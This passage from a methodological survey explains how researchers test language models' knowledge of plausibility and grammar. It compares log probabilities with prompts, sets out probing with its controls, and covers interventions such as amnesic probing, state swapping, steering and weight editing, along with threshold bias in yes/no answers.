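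In a second experiment, the results depended on whether the critical word or the whole sentence was scored. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd after a sentence about a cute child, but makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. The critical word, such as "beak", was more probable in the context that made sense of it for 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model. The whole sentence was more probable in that context for only 76% to 84% of items. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is less surprising in either context, so including these later words dilutes the difference.

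### Do a model's answers report its own probabilities?

Linguists use people's judgements about sentences because these are supposed to reflect the speaker's own knowledge of the language. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked whether models' judgements also reflect their own knowledge. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 grammar pairs, using eight prompts.

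Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and larger ones were more accurate when asked directly. Both methods gave good scores, but they often disagreed about which pairs were difficult. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the pairs and kappa would be 0. At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agree on about 86%.

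Even this weak agreement doesn't show that a model consults its own probabilities. Two models trained on similar text will have similar probabilities, so one model's answers will also match the other's probabilities to some extent. Song and colleagues therefore measured how strongly model A's preferences in its answers correlated with its own log probability differences and with those of another model, B. If A's answers report its own probabilities, this should hold even when B is nearly identical to A:

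correlation(A's answers, A's probabilities) > correlation(A's answers, B's probabilities)

The closest comparisons were between versions of the same model that started training from different random weights. The researchers used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of these other versions, and the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The result was the same for word prediction, including in nonsensical text where neither word was right, and when the researchers looked only at the largest models.

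A model's answers to direct questions can contain accurate information about English, but researchers can't treat them as a measurement of the probabilities that the same model uses to write English.

The result can't show that models are unable to report their probabilities, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might succeed. The design is also limited because using more similar models makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer differences for their answers to reveal. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after extra training to do so, and their study didn't control for how similar the models were. Song and colleagues also didn't test plausibility, so applying their conclusion to semantic minimal pairs is an extrapolation.

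### When forced choice does better

Stress can change what a sentence means. Suppose that Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, because the teacher got nothing else. "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because her friend got one too. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, wrote 282 pairs of this kind, in which the sentences differ only in which word is stressed:

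| Type | Pairs | Context | Better sentence | Stress in the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 52 | A pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. | Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR. | DRINKS |
| Answer to a question | 50 | Who did Phil give a book to? | Phil gave a book to the SENATOR. | BOOK |
| "Too" | 50 | The senior engineer got a bonus, | and the JUNIOR engineer got a bonus, too. | BONUS |
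| "Mostly" and similar words | 40 | Dolly usually pays cash for rugs. | Dolly mostly uses CASH to buy rugs. | RUGS |
| Negation | 40 | Sarah considered a green shirt but bought a red one. | Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt. | SHIRT |
| Contrast after negation | 50 | Sandy didn't unlock the door. | The door is still LOCKED. | DOOR |

Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which made 2,256 pairs. The 17 models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. Pasternak compared log probabilities with four prompts. Two were forced-choice prompts that asked whether sentence A or B was better in the context, and two asked yes-or-no questions about single sentences.

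Each forced-choice question appeared twice, with the sentences in opposite orders. If d is the strength of a model's preference for the better sentence and b is its bias towards the letter A, both in log odds, then the right letter leads by d + b when the better sentence is A and by d − b when it is B. Pasternak added the two, which gives 2d, so the bias cancels. If d is 1 and b is 3, the model would write "A" both times and be wrong once, but the item would count as correct. This method is good for detecting a weak preference, but it can make a model look more reliable than its written answers would suggest.

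Log probabilities did better than chance for all 17 models, and better than the prompts in the smaller models. The larger models scored slightly above chance even without the contexts, so some stress patterns must be more natural than others, but scores with the contexts were much higher. Among the larger models, five combinations of model and forced-choice prompt did significantly better than log probabilities. Four of these, all involving Gemma 4, did so by a wide margin. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored highest, with 95.3% on one forced-choice prompt and 91.7% on the other. The yes-or-no prompts generally did worse than the forced-choice prompts.

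Pasternak suggests that the formatting is responsible. Models rarely put a word in bold for no apparent reason, and nothing in the contexts was in bold. When a researcher measures sentence probabilities, the low probability of bold type may obscure the model's preference about which word to stress. In a forced-choice question, the bold type is already in the prompt, so the model can compare the sentences side by side without having to produce bold type itself.

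Both sentences in a pair contain a marked word, so a uniform bias against marking would lower both log probabilities equally and cancel out. This explanation therefore works only if the bias varies for reasons unrelated to the context. For example, the model might assign a higher probability to bold on the last word of a sentence than on the second.

If the explanation is right, stranger formatting should reduce accuracy more for log probabilities than for forced choice. Pasternak tested this by replacing the usual markers with ten random strings of punctuation, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell overall, but log probabilities still did better than chance in every model, so what the models had learned about stress wasn't limited to familiar formatting. As predicted, forced choice lost less accuracy, and it now did significantly better than log probabilities in 12 cases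 instead of five. The difference in lost accuracy remained when Pasternak controlled for the original scores, which were often higher for log probabilities.

The experiment supports the explanation but does not establish that formatting is the whole cause. Pasternak tested only instruction-tuned models, and tuning had lowered the accuracy of Mistral's probabilities on the nanny pairs. Testing the base versions would show how much of the gap comes from tuning. It would also be useful to put marked words in the contexts, so that bold type was no longer unexpected.

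### Which method measures what a model knows?

On one reading, probabilities are the more accurate measure because they determine what the model writes. Answers to questions about sentences might draw on knowledge more like factual knowledge, much as a person can recite a grammar rule from a textbook without following it in conversation. If so, even a perfect score on the questions wouldn't show how the model uses language. Song and colleagues found no sign that a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, which fits this view.

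Pasternak offers another reading, in which the two methods test different but equally important abilities. A model has to interpret the text it receives and produce text in reply, and it may use different knowledge for each. Probabilities would then be closer to a test of production, and questions to a test of comprehension. This also fits the results from Song and colleagues, since a test of comprehension needn't predict what the model would write.

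Sentence probabilities and direct questions don't cleanly separate production from comprehension. To give "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" the higher probability, a model has to use the question before it, which is a kind of comprehension, and in a forced-choice test it still has to produce a letter. Comparing accuracy can't settle which interpretation of the results is right, because a method can get more answers right and still measure the wrong thing. A base model's probabilities are the most direct evidence of what word prediction teaches it about meaning, while answers to direct questions are more relevant to whether a chatbot can use a difference in meaning when someone asks about it.

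### Access to token probabilities at the end of 2026

Scoring a sentence requires the log probability of every token in it, including unlikely ones. Few commercial services provide these probabilities for their own models. Hu and Levy noted that OpenAI had removed access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they turn off reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to *GPT All-Model API*, a reference from the reseller EvoLink, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also return log probabilities with reasoning off, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

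Even where the option to return token probabilities exists, it covers only the tokens that the model generates and, according to the code of AI SDK, at most the 20 most likely candidates at each position. After "The archer released the", the list would probably include "arrow" but not "interview". The option is therefore of little use for scoring sentences, but it works well for forced-choice questions, where the answers "A" and "B" should both be near the top of the list.

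Anthropic lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that requests for log probabilities are ignored and the matching field in the reply is always empty. Google has withdrawn log probabilities from its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the change was intended and applied to all 3.X models.

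Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the practical alternative. Researchers who run one themselves can read every probability, as Pasternak did with the free software package minicons. Amazon's Bedrock service can also return log probabilities for imported models such as Llama and Qwen, according to brainai-pro's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock* (2025). It can return them for the prompt as well as the generated text, so researchers can score sentences they have written.

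### A rule for choosing

Log probabilities are the better choice for a base model, or for any model with fewer than about ten billion parameters. Small models may fail because they can't handle direct questions, so their answers add little evidence unless they are good.

For larger instruction-tuned models, it is best to use both methods and report both. The model size at which direct questions start to do better than sentence probabilities varies. It was about 70 billion parameters for grammar in the models that Song and colleagues tested, but one forced-choice prompt did better with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A short set of very easy pairs is a better guide than size to whether direct questions work for a model. If a model can't reliably say that a teacher buying a laptop is more plausible than a laptop buying a teacher, its answers about harder pairs mean little.

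The choice of method also depends on the style of the material. In ordinary prose, a difference in log probability is easy to interpret if the pairs are well matched. If the test depends on unusual formatting, forced choice is likely to be more accurate for a model that passes the easy pairs. Pasternak suggests that the same may be true of dialects and grammatical nonsense, but nobody has shown this yet.

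When a service returns no probabilities, the best option is forced choice, in which the model sees both sentences and picks one. Each pair is shown in both orders and with several wordings of the question, since the best prompt for one model can fail with another. An item counts as correct only if the model picks the correct sentence in both orders, so random answers would score 25%. A high score on well-controlled pairs is evidence that the model can use the difference in meaning. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has trouble with the question, and results from an open-weight model can't settle which is true of a closed one.

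## Looking inside the model with probes and interventions

Kauf and colleagues' probes could distinguish plausible sentences from implausible ones, but the strength of such evidence depends on how researchers build the probe and which other explanations they rule out. Interventions can then test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Building a probe

The researcher first runs the model on each labelled sentence, such as those in the laptop and nanny pairs, and saves the hidden state for one token at one layer.

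A probe's results depend on which token's hidden state it uses. In a model that processes text from left to right, a hidden state can reflect only its own token and the text before it. After "The archer released the", the states are identical whether "arrow" or "interview" comes next, so a probe at that point can't distinguish the two sentences. Researchers often use the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that hidden states at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

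The researcher also has to choose the layer without looking at the test sentences. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose their layers by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the training sentences and checking the probe on that part.

Next the researcher fits a logistic regression classifier, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is plausible. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

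A mass-mean probe is simpler. It averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

θ = mean of plausible states − mean of implausible states

To classify a state x, the researcher subtracts the overall mean from it and takes the dot product of the result with θ. This projects the state onto the line joining the two class means. If the dot product is positive, the state is classified as "plausible".

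Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but a made-up example with two is enough to follow the calculation:

| Sentence | Hidden state | Minus the overall mean (3, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | (6, 3) | (3, 0) | 12 |
| The nanny tutored the boy | (4, 5) | (1, 2) | 8 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −8 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | −12 |

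The plausible mean is (5, 4) and the implausible mean is (1, 2), so θ is (4, 2). A new sentence with the state (4, 2) becomes (1, −1) after centring and scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, so the probe classifies it as plausible. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this score into a probability of 0.88.

Logistic regression would also classify all four sentences correctly, but with enough training it would converge to the direction (1, 1), which separates the classes by the widest margin. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can be the wrong direction for an intervention. In the example, adding (4, 2) to the state of either implausible sentence gives the state of its plausible partner, but adding a multiple of (1, 1) never does. When the test sentences are of the same kind as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark also correct the mass-mean score for how the states vary within each class.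 This improves the classification and leaves θ unchanged, so it can still be used for interventions.

The last step is to test the probe on sentences it wasn't fitted to, preferably of a different kind. Lepori and colleagues computed difference vectors from the sentences about ovens, freezers and sighs in *Shades of Zero*, where the impossible events break physical laws. They then tested the vectors on biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings, and on sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher". The vectors still separated the categories in models with at least two billion parameters, but results for smaller models were mixed.

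### When the probe learns the task

A flexible classifier with enough training examples can learn almost any labelling, including a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

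They used hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech.

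*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. Researchers still use control tasks, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a standard baseline, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the random labels to the shortcut a probe might take. The probes in that study may have been reading a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave all the states at a position the same random label. In a plausibility test built from templates, the equivalent would be to give all the sentences from one template the same random label.

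Shuffling the labels of the training sentences is a simpler control. Li and Kim fitted each grammar probe to a random sample of sentences, usually 1,600, repeated this 100 times, and compared the results with those of probes fitted to shuffled labels. They also fitted probes at the token just before a sentence could become ungrammatical, where nothing yet indicated whether it was grammatical. These probes scored between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above the shuffled-label probes, so Li and Kim counted a probe as successful only if it scored at least five points higher than its shuffled-label version.

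A probe can have high selectivity even if the hidden states don't encode plausibility, because random labels are unrelated to sentence length and word frequency as well as to plausibility. If the plausible sentences in a set are shorter, a probe that uses only length will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. The review therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property.

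### When the probe reads something else

A text-only baseline tests how much a classifier can do without the model's hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 600 million parameters a set of premises and a conclusion that either followed from them or had a single change that made it false. They trained probes on 29 types of argument at a time and tested them on the thirtieth. The probes' AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a score based only on shared words and 0.642 for a probe on the output of a separate text encoder. On the 73 false conclusions that had almost exactly the same words as the true ones, the probes' AUC was still 0.897.

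Another task was to work out where an ant ends up after a series of moves. Each false answer was the true endpoint of a different path, so an answer alone gave no clue to whether it was correct, and a probe given only the answer had an AUC of exactly 0.500. On short paths, a probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.70.

Word position can also mislead a probe. In "The doctor treated the lawyer", the doctor is both the one who acts and the one mentioned first. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) separates the two with passive sentences, using a probe that gives a probability to each word in the vocabulary. The score is the logarithm of the probability of "doctor" divided by that of "lawyer":

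| Sentence | The doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Acts, comes first | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Acts, comes second | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Is acted on, comes first | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Is acted on, comes second | −2.38 |

The sign of the score depends on the role, and position changes only the score's size. The average is +8.56 when the doctor acts and −1.69 when the lawyer does, a difference of 10.25. Comparing the averages is better than relying on the sign because the scores lean towards "doctor" overall. That may be partly because doctors are usually the ones who treat people.

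Testing a probe on new constructions can reveal shortcuts that its designer didn't think of. Marks and Tegmark point out that earlier truth probes failed on statements with "not". A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Beijing is in China" could succeed by detecting that Beijing and China are closely associated. In "The city of Beijing is not in China", the association is just as strong but the statement is false. Training on both kinds of sentence makes this shortcut less reliable, and it improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets. Semantic probes need the same kind of testing. For example, a plausibility probe should work on the "guest" and "medication" sentences, where the implausible word is the one that fits the topic.

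### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property that a probe finds in its hidden states, by removing the property and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting words.

The removal subtracts from each centred state x the part that lies along the probe's direction θ. That part is (θ·x / θ·θ) θ, and in the two-number example θ·θ is 20. For "The teacher bought the laptop", whose centred state is (3, 0), the part is 12/20 × (4, 2) = (2.4, 1.2), and subtracting it leaves (0.6, −1.2). The same calculation for "The laptop bought the teacher" gives the same result. The two nanny sentences also end up with the same state as each other, so no probe can separate the plausible sentence in either pair from the implausible one.

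In a real model, one direction is rarely enough. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left. They stopped when a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are their results for BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. (The figure is so high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.)

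| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no relation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it affected the model's word predictions. For example, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not harm the predictions.

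In the row for grammatical relations, targeted removal reduced accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional states reduced it nearly as much. The drop is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The evidence for parts of speech is much better. Targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about four for random removal, and accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech and retrained the final step.

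The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words to be predicted, removing phrase information from the middle layers did lower accuracy. BERT may have already used the information before the last layer. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that had disappeared from an earlier one.

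### Swapping hidden states within a minimal pair

As in the Eiffel Tower example, Marks and Tegmark swapped hidden states between two prompts, here true-or-false prompts that differ in one word. Both begin with two labelled examples. One then continues "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and the other is the same but with "Chicago" instead of "Toronto".

For each token and layer, researchers ran LLaMA-2-13B on the Chicago prompt, replaced the hidden state at that position with the one from the Toronto run, and recorded log P("TRUE") − log P("FALSE").

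Suppose this difference is −4 for Chicago and +4 for Toronto. A swap that raises the Chicago value to +2 closes 6/8, or 75%, of the gap between them.

Three groups of states had a large effect. The first was at the name of the city, where swapping a state is much like editing the prompt and so reveals little about how the model represents truth. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the states already encode the answer the model is about to give. The third and interesting group was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Replacing a state at the full stop pushed the model towards "TRUE", even though the word "Chicago" was still in the prompt.

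*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a similar progression for who did what. It uses prompts of the form "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and swaps in states from a prompt about a linguist. The swap works at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

The state at the full stop might represent whether the statement is true, or it might just carry the name "Toronto" forward. To help separate these explanations, Marks and Tegmark next took θ from the sentences about cities and added it to the states of false statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The mass-mean direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, and 0.90 when they subtracted it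 from true statements. A city's name can't explain this, since the Spanish sentences mention no cities. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although both probes classified the sentences about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions had similar effects.

One of their controls weakens the conclusion. They computed another direction by comparing likely and unlikely endings in text unrelated to facts, and it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones, so part of the effect may come from probability.

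Swaps need a control too, because replacing a state can change the output just by destroying what was there. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the state at the second mention of a name and found that the effect reversed during training. The change was −4.123 with states from matched prompts and −4.126 with states from random prompts, so the particular name in the replacement made almost no difference. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) used a different check, running one version of the swap that only deleted the old concept and another that only added the new one.

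Researchers who have a full hypothesis about the steps a model takes usually test it by measuring interchange intervention accuracy. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) defines this as the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

### Steering a model towards the impossible

Lepori and colleagues tested whether their difference vectors affect what a model writes. They wrote 30 new sentence beginnings and gave them to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. As the model wrote, they added one of the vectors, multiplied by five, to the hidden state of every token at one layer. Each vector pointed from probable events towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable ones. For each beginning, they took the five most probable next tokens and let the model continue each by up to four more tokens.

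Here are some of Gemma's continuations:

| Vector | "Someone measured the furniture using a" | "Someone fed the child with a" |
|---|---|---|
| None | tape measure, ruler | spoon, bottle of milk |
| Improbable | tape measure, 3D scanner | spoon, bowl of soup |
| Impossible | telescope, microscope | song, video game |
| Inconceivable | word, team | smile, team |

They then measured how surprising each continuation was to the same model without the vector. In both models, surprisal was generally lowest with no vector and rose with the improbable, impossible and inconceivable vectors, in that order, as expected. But the vectors did not work in every example. With the inconceivable vector, Llama continued "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club".

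Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared the steered text only with unsteered text, and adding any vector might make a model's output stranger. That would not as easily explain the order of the categories, but the vector for inconceivable events may also be longer, since those sentences differ most from the probable ones. Steering with random vectors of the same lengths would test this. The kinds of word in the continuations are better evidence than the surprisals, because a telescope is a physical object that can't measure furniture, whereas a team isn't a tool at all.

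### Ablating and editing weights

Interventions on hidden states last for one text. Changing the weights affects every text the model processes afterwards.

The simplest intervention is to ablate a neuron, one of the intermediate numbers a layer computes, by setting its outgoing weights to zero. This removes all its influence on the rest of the model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons that responded selectively to semantic roles, such as the agent, who performs an action. Ablating the "agent" neurons made medium-sized models better at identifying agents, whereas it should have made them worse if the neurons were helping. The F1 score for agents, which combines how many agents the model finds with how many of its answers are right, rose by 14.4%. So a neuron can respond to a role without helping the model identify it. The study suggests that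 these neurons were redundant or poorly coordinated with the rest of the model.

Researchers can also edit a weight matrix W so that a chosen input k gives a new output v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For the input k, the added term equals the difference between the old output and v. The term doesn't affect the output for inputs perpendicular to k, but it changes the output for other inputs in proportion to their overlap with k. An edit meant to make "The laptop bought the teacher" more probable could therefore affect sentences about tablets or tutors, so a good test includes such sentences. Even an edit without these side effects shows only that changing those weights can change the behaviour, since the original knowledge may be stored elsewhere.

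Work on weights has mostly concerned grammar. Li and Kim describe studies in which a small number of units accounted for a model's preference for grammatical sentences. To get comparable evidence about plausibility, researchers would need to ablate the units that matter for the laptop pairs, separately ablate the same number of random units, and check that only the first ablation lowers accuracy on plausibility specifically.

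### States the model never normally enters

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an intervention using any of these methods can create a hidden state that no ordinary text would produce. The model's reaction to that state may reveal little about how the model normally works.

Grant and colleagues' simplest example has two numbers per state. Suppose all natural states lie on or inside a circle of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They found that three common methods produce unnatural states in real models. This can be harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It is a problem if the new state activates a pathway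 that ordinary text never uses, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting such pathways in four models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test sentences, so the models' answers didn't change. They then ran a common method that searches for the part of a hidden state that changes the answer when swapped. In the versions where the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal activity, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on a test of whether the next word should be "he" or "she" depended mainly on those pathways. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones didn't help identify the false successes.

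In their own check, the researchers force the neurons in later layers to stay within the ranges they have on ordinary text, and see whether the intervention's effect survives. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% failed in one test of subject-verb agreement, where the researchers had deliberately kept the search away from the most likely directions. These figures may be too low, because the check often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

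The objection is therefore most serious for methods that search for an effective intervention, and for large changes such as multiplying a vector by five. Swapping a complete state between two real sentences is safer, but the combination can still be unnatural. For example, the model may have "Chicago" at one token and a state from the Toronto sentence at another.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

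For the laptop pairs, the possible findings support different conclusions:

| Finding | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the plausible sentence the higher probability | The output is sensitive to a difference between the sentences | What inside the model produces the preference |
| A probe separates the sentences and passes the controls | The hidden states contain information about plausibility | Whether the model uses it |
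| Removing the probe's directions lowers pair accuracy more than random removal does | The model depends on something in those directions | Whether they carry only plausibility |
| Swapping or shifting a state changes the preference as predicted | That state can control the output | Whether the model normally works the same way |

No single finding meets all of Yetman's conditions for representation. Even after a successful probe and intervention, researchers still need behavioural tests to show that the ability persists across new wordings and contexts.

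Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones in every row of the table. A linear probe may fail because the model stores the information in a more complicated form, and removing a direction may have no effect because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

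## Where behavioural tests and internal probes disagree

On Kauf and colleagues' sentences, log probabilities and probes gave similar results, and both did better on the laptop sentences than on the nanny sentences. In other studies the two disagree, sometimes completely. A disagreement can mean that a model has information it doesn't use. It can also come from how a researcher turns the model's numbers into an answer, or from a probe that tests for the wrong thing.

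### A model that always answers yes

In the logic task from the previous section, Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each conclusion followed from its premises, with YES and NO as the options. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Reversing the order of the options made no difference. Yet the probes on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964.

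The researchers also measured what they call the margin, which is the model's token score for YES minus its token score for NO. The model computes these scores from its hidden states. If YES and NO are the only options, it answers YES when the margin is positive and NO when it is negative.

The margin's AUC was 0.887, so most of the information that the probe detected had reached the model's output. That information didn't affect the answers because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

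Some made-up margins show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 5 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 8 | YES | 3 | YES |
| Valid | 6 | YES | 1 | YES |
| Invalid | 4 | YES | −1 | NO |
| Invalid | 2 | YES | −3 | NO |

Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1, but only two of the four original answers are correct. Subtracting 5 from every margin makes all four correct.

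Villuri and colleagues made the same kind of correction to the real margins. As with the probes, they tested the correction on types of argument they hadn't used to choose it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well, and that requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin to nearly zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, but hardly changed the AUC. Estimating the correction from prompts with placeholder text instead of a real argument raised accuracy only to 56%, so it is safer to estimate the bias from real test items.

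Comparing two scores removes a constant bias, because the bias changes both scores equally. Applying this to minimal pairs is an inference, but it would explain why a model can do well on pairs and badly when asked about one sentence at a time. Base Mistral, for example, usually gave the plausible nanny sentence a higher log probability, but it did worse than guessing when asked a yes-or-no question about each sentence separately. Giving the same answer to every sentence would score 0% on that test, so Mistral's score of 14% suggests a strong bias towards one answer. A bias that varies from sentence to sentence, such as a preference for common words, cancels only if the researcher has matched the sentences for it.

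### Three explanations for answers at chance

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than guessing. Comparing the AUCs of the margin and the probe helps to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | High | High | Subtracting a constant, or adding worked examples |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | A method that uses the hidden states |
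| Absent knowledge | Low | Low | Neither of these |

The readout, the model's last step, turns the final hidden state into token scores. The margin, which is the difference between the YES and NO scores, depends on the hidden state along only one direction. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and validity affects only the second. If the margin depends only on the first, a probe can detect validity in the hidden state even though the margin doesn't change with it.

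The small Qwen model's main problem was its threshold. The model's readout was also slightly misaligned, since it separated valid from invalid conclusions only about 75% as well as the probe's direction did. In the four-billion-parameter version, the readout's direction and the probe's separated them equally well.

The ant task tested whether the method could also detect missing knowledge. The small model again output YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, so the hidden states contained some information that the readout largely missed.

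The model's answers looked the same in the logic task and on both kinds of path, but had different causes. For the longer paths, Villuri and colleagues describe the answer as both "absent" and "undetected". "Undetected" is more accurate, because a different probe might have found the answer.

The probe's high AUC on the logic task also needs qualifying, because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible whatever the premises were. When the researchers trained new probes without the premises, the AUC was still 0.817. For invalid conclusions made by negating a sentence, it was 0.933. For those made by swapping who did what, it was only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The results on swapped conclusions are therefore much better evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

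### Larger models and different prompts

Three sizes of the same model gave these results on the logic task:

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after correcting the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
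| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model scored lower than the middle one on written answers, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and it got 93.7% of the others right. The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in both larger models. These results can't show whether today's much larger models have a comparable gap.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. They compared 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the margin's AUC varied much less. Two prompts can therefore give very different accuracies even though the model separates valid from invalid conclusions about equally well with both.

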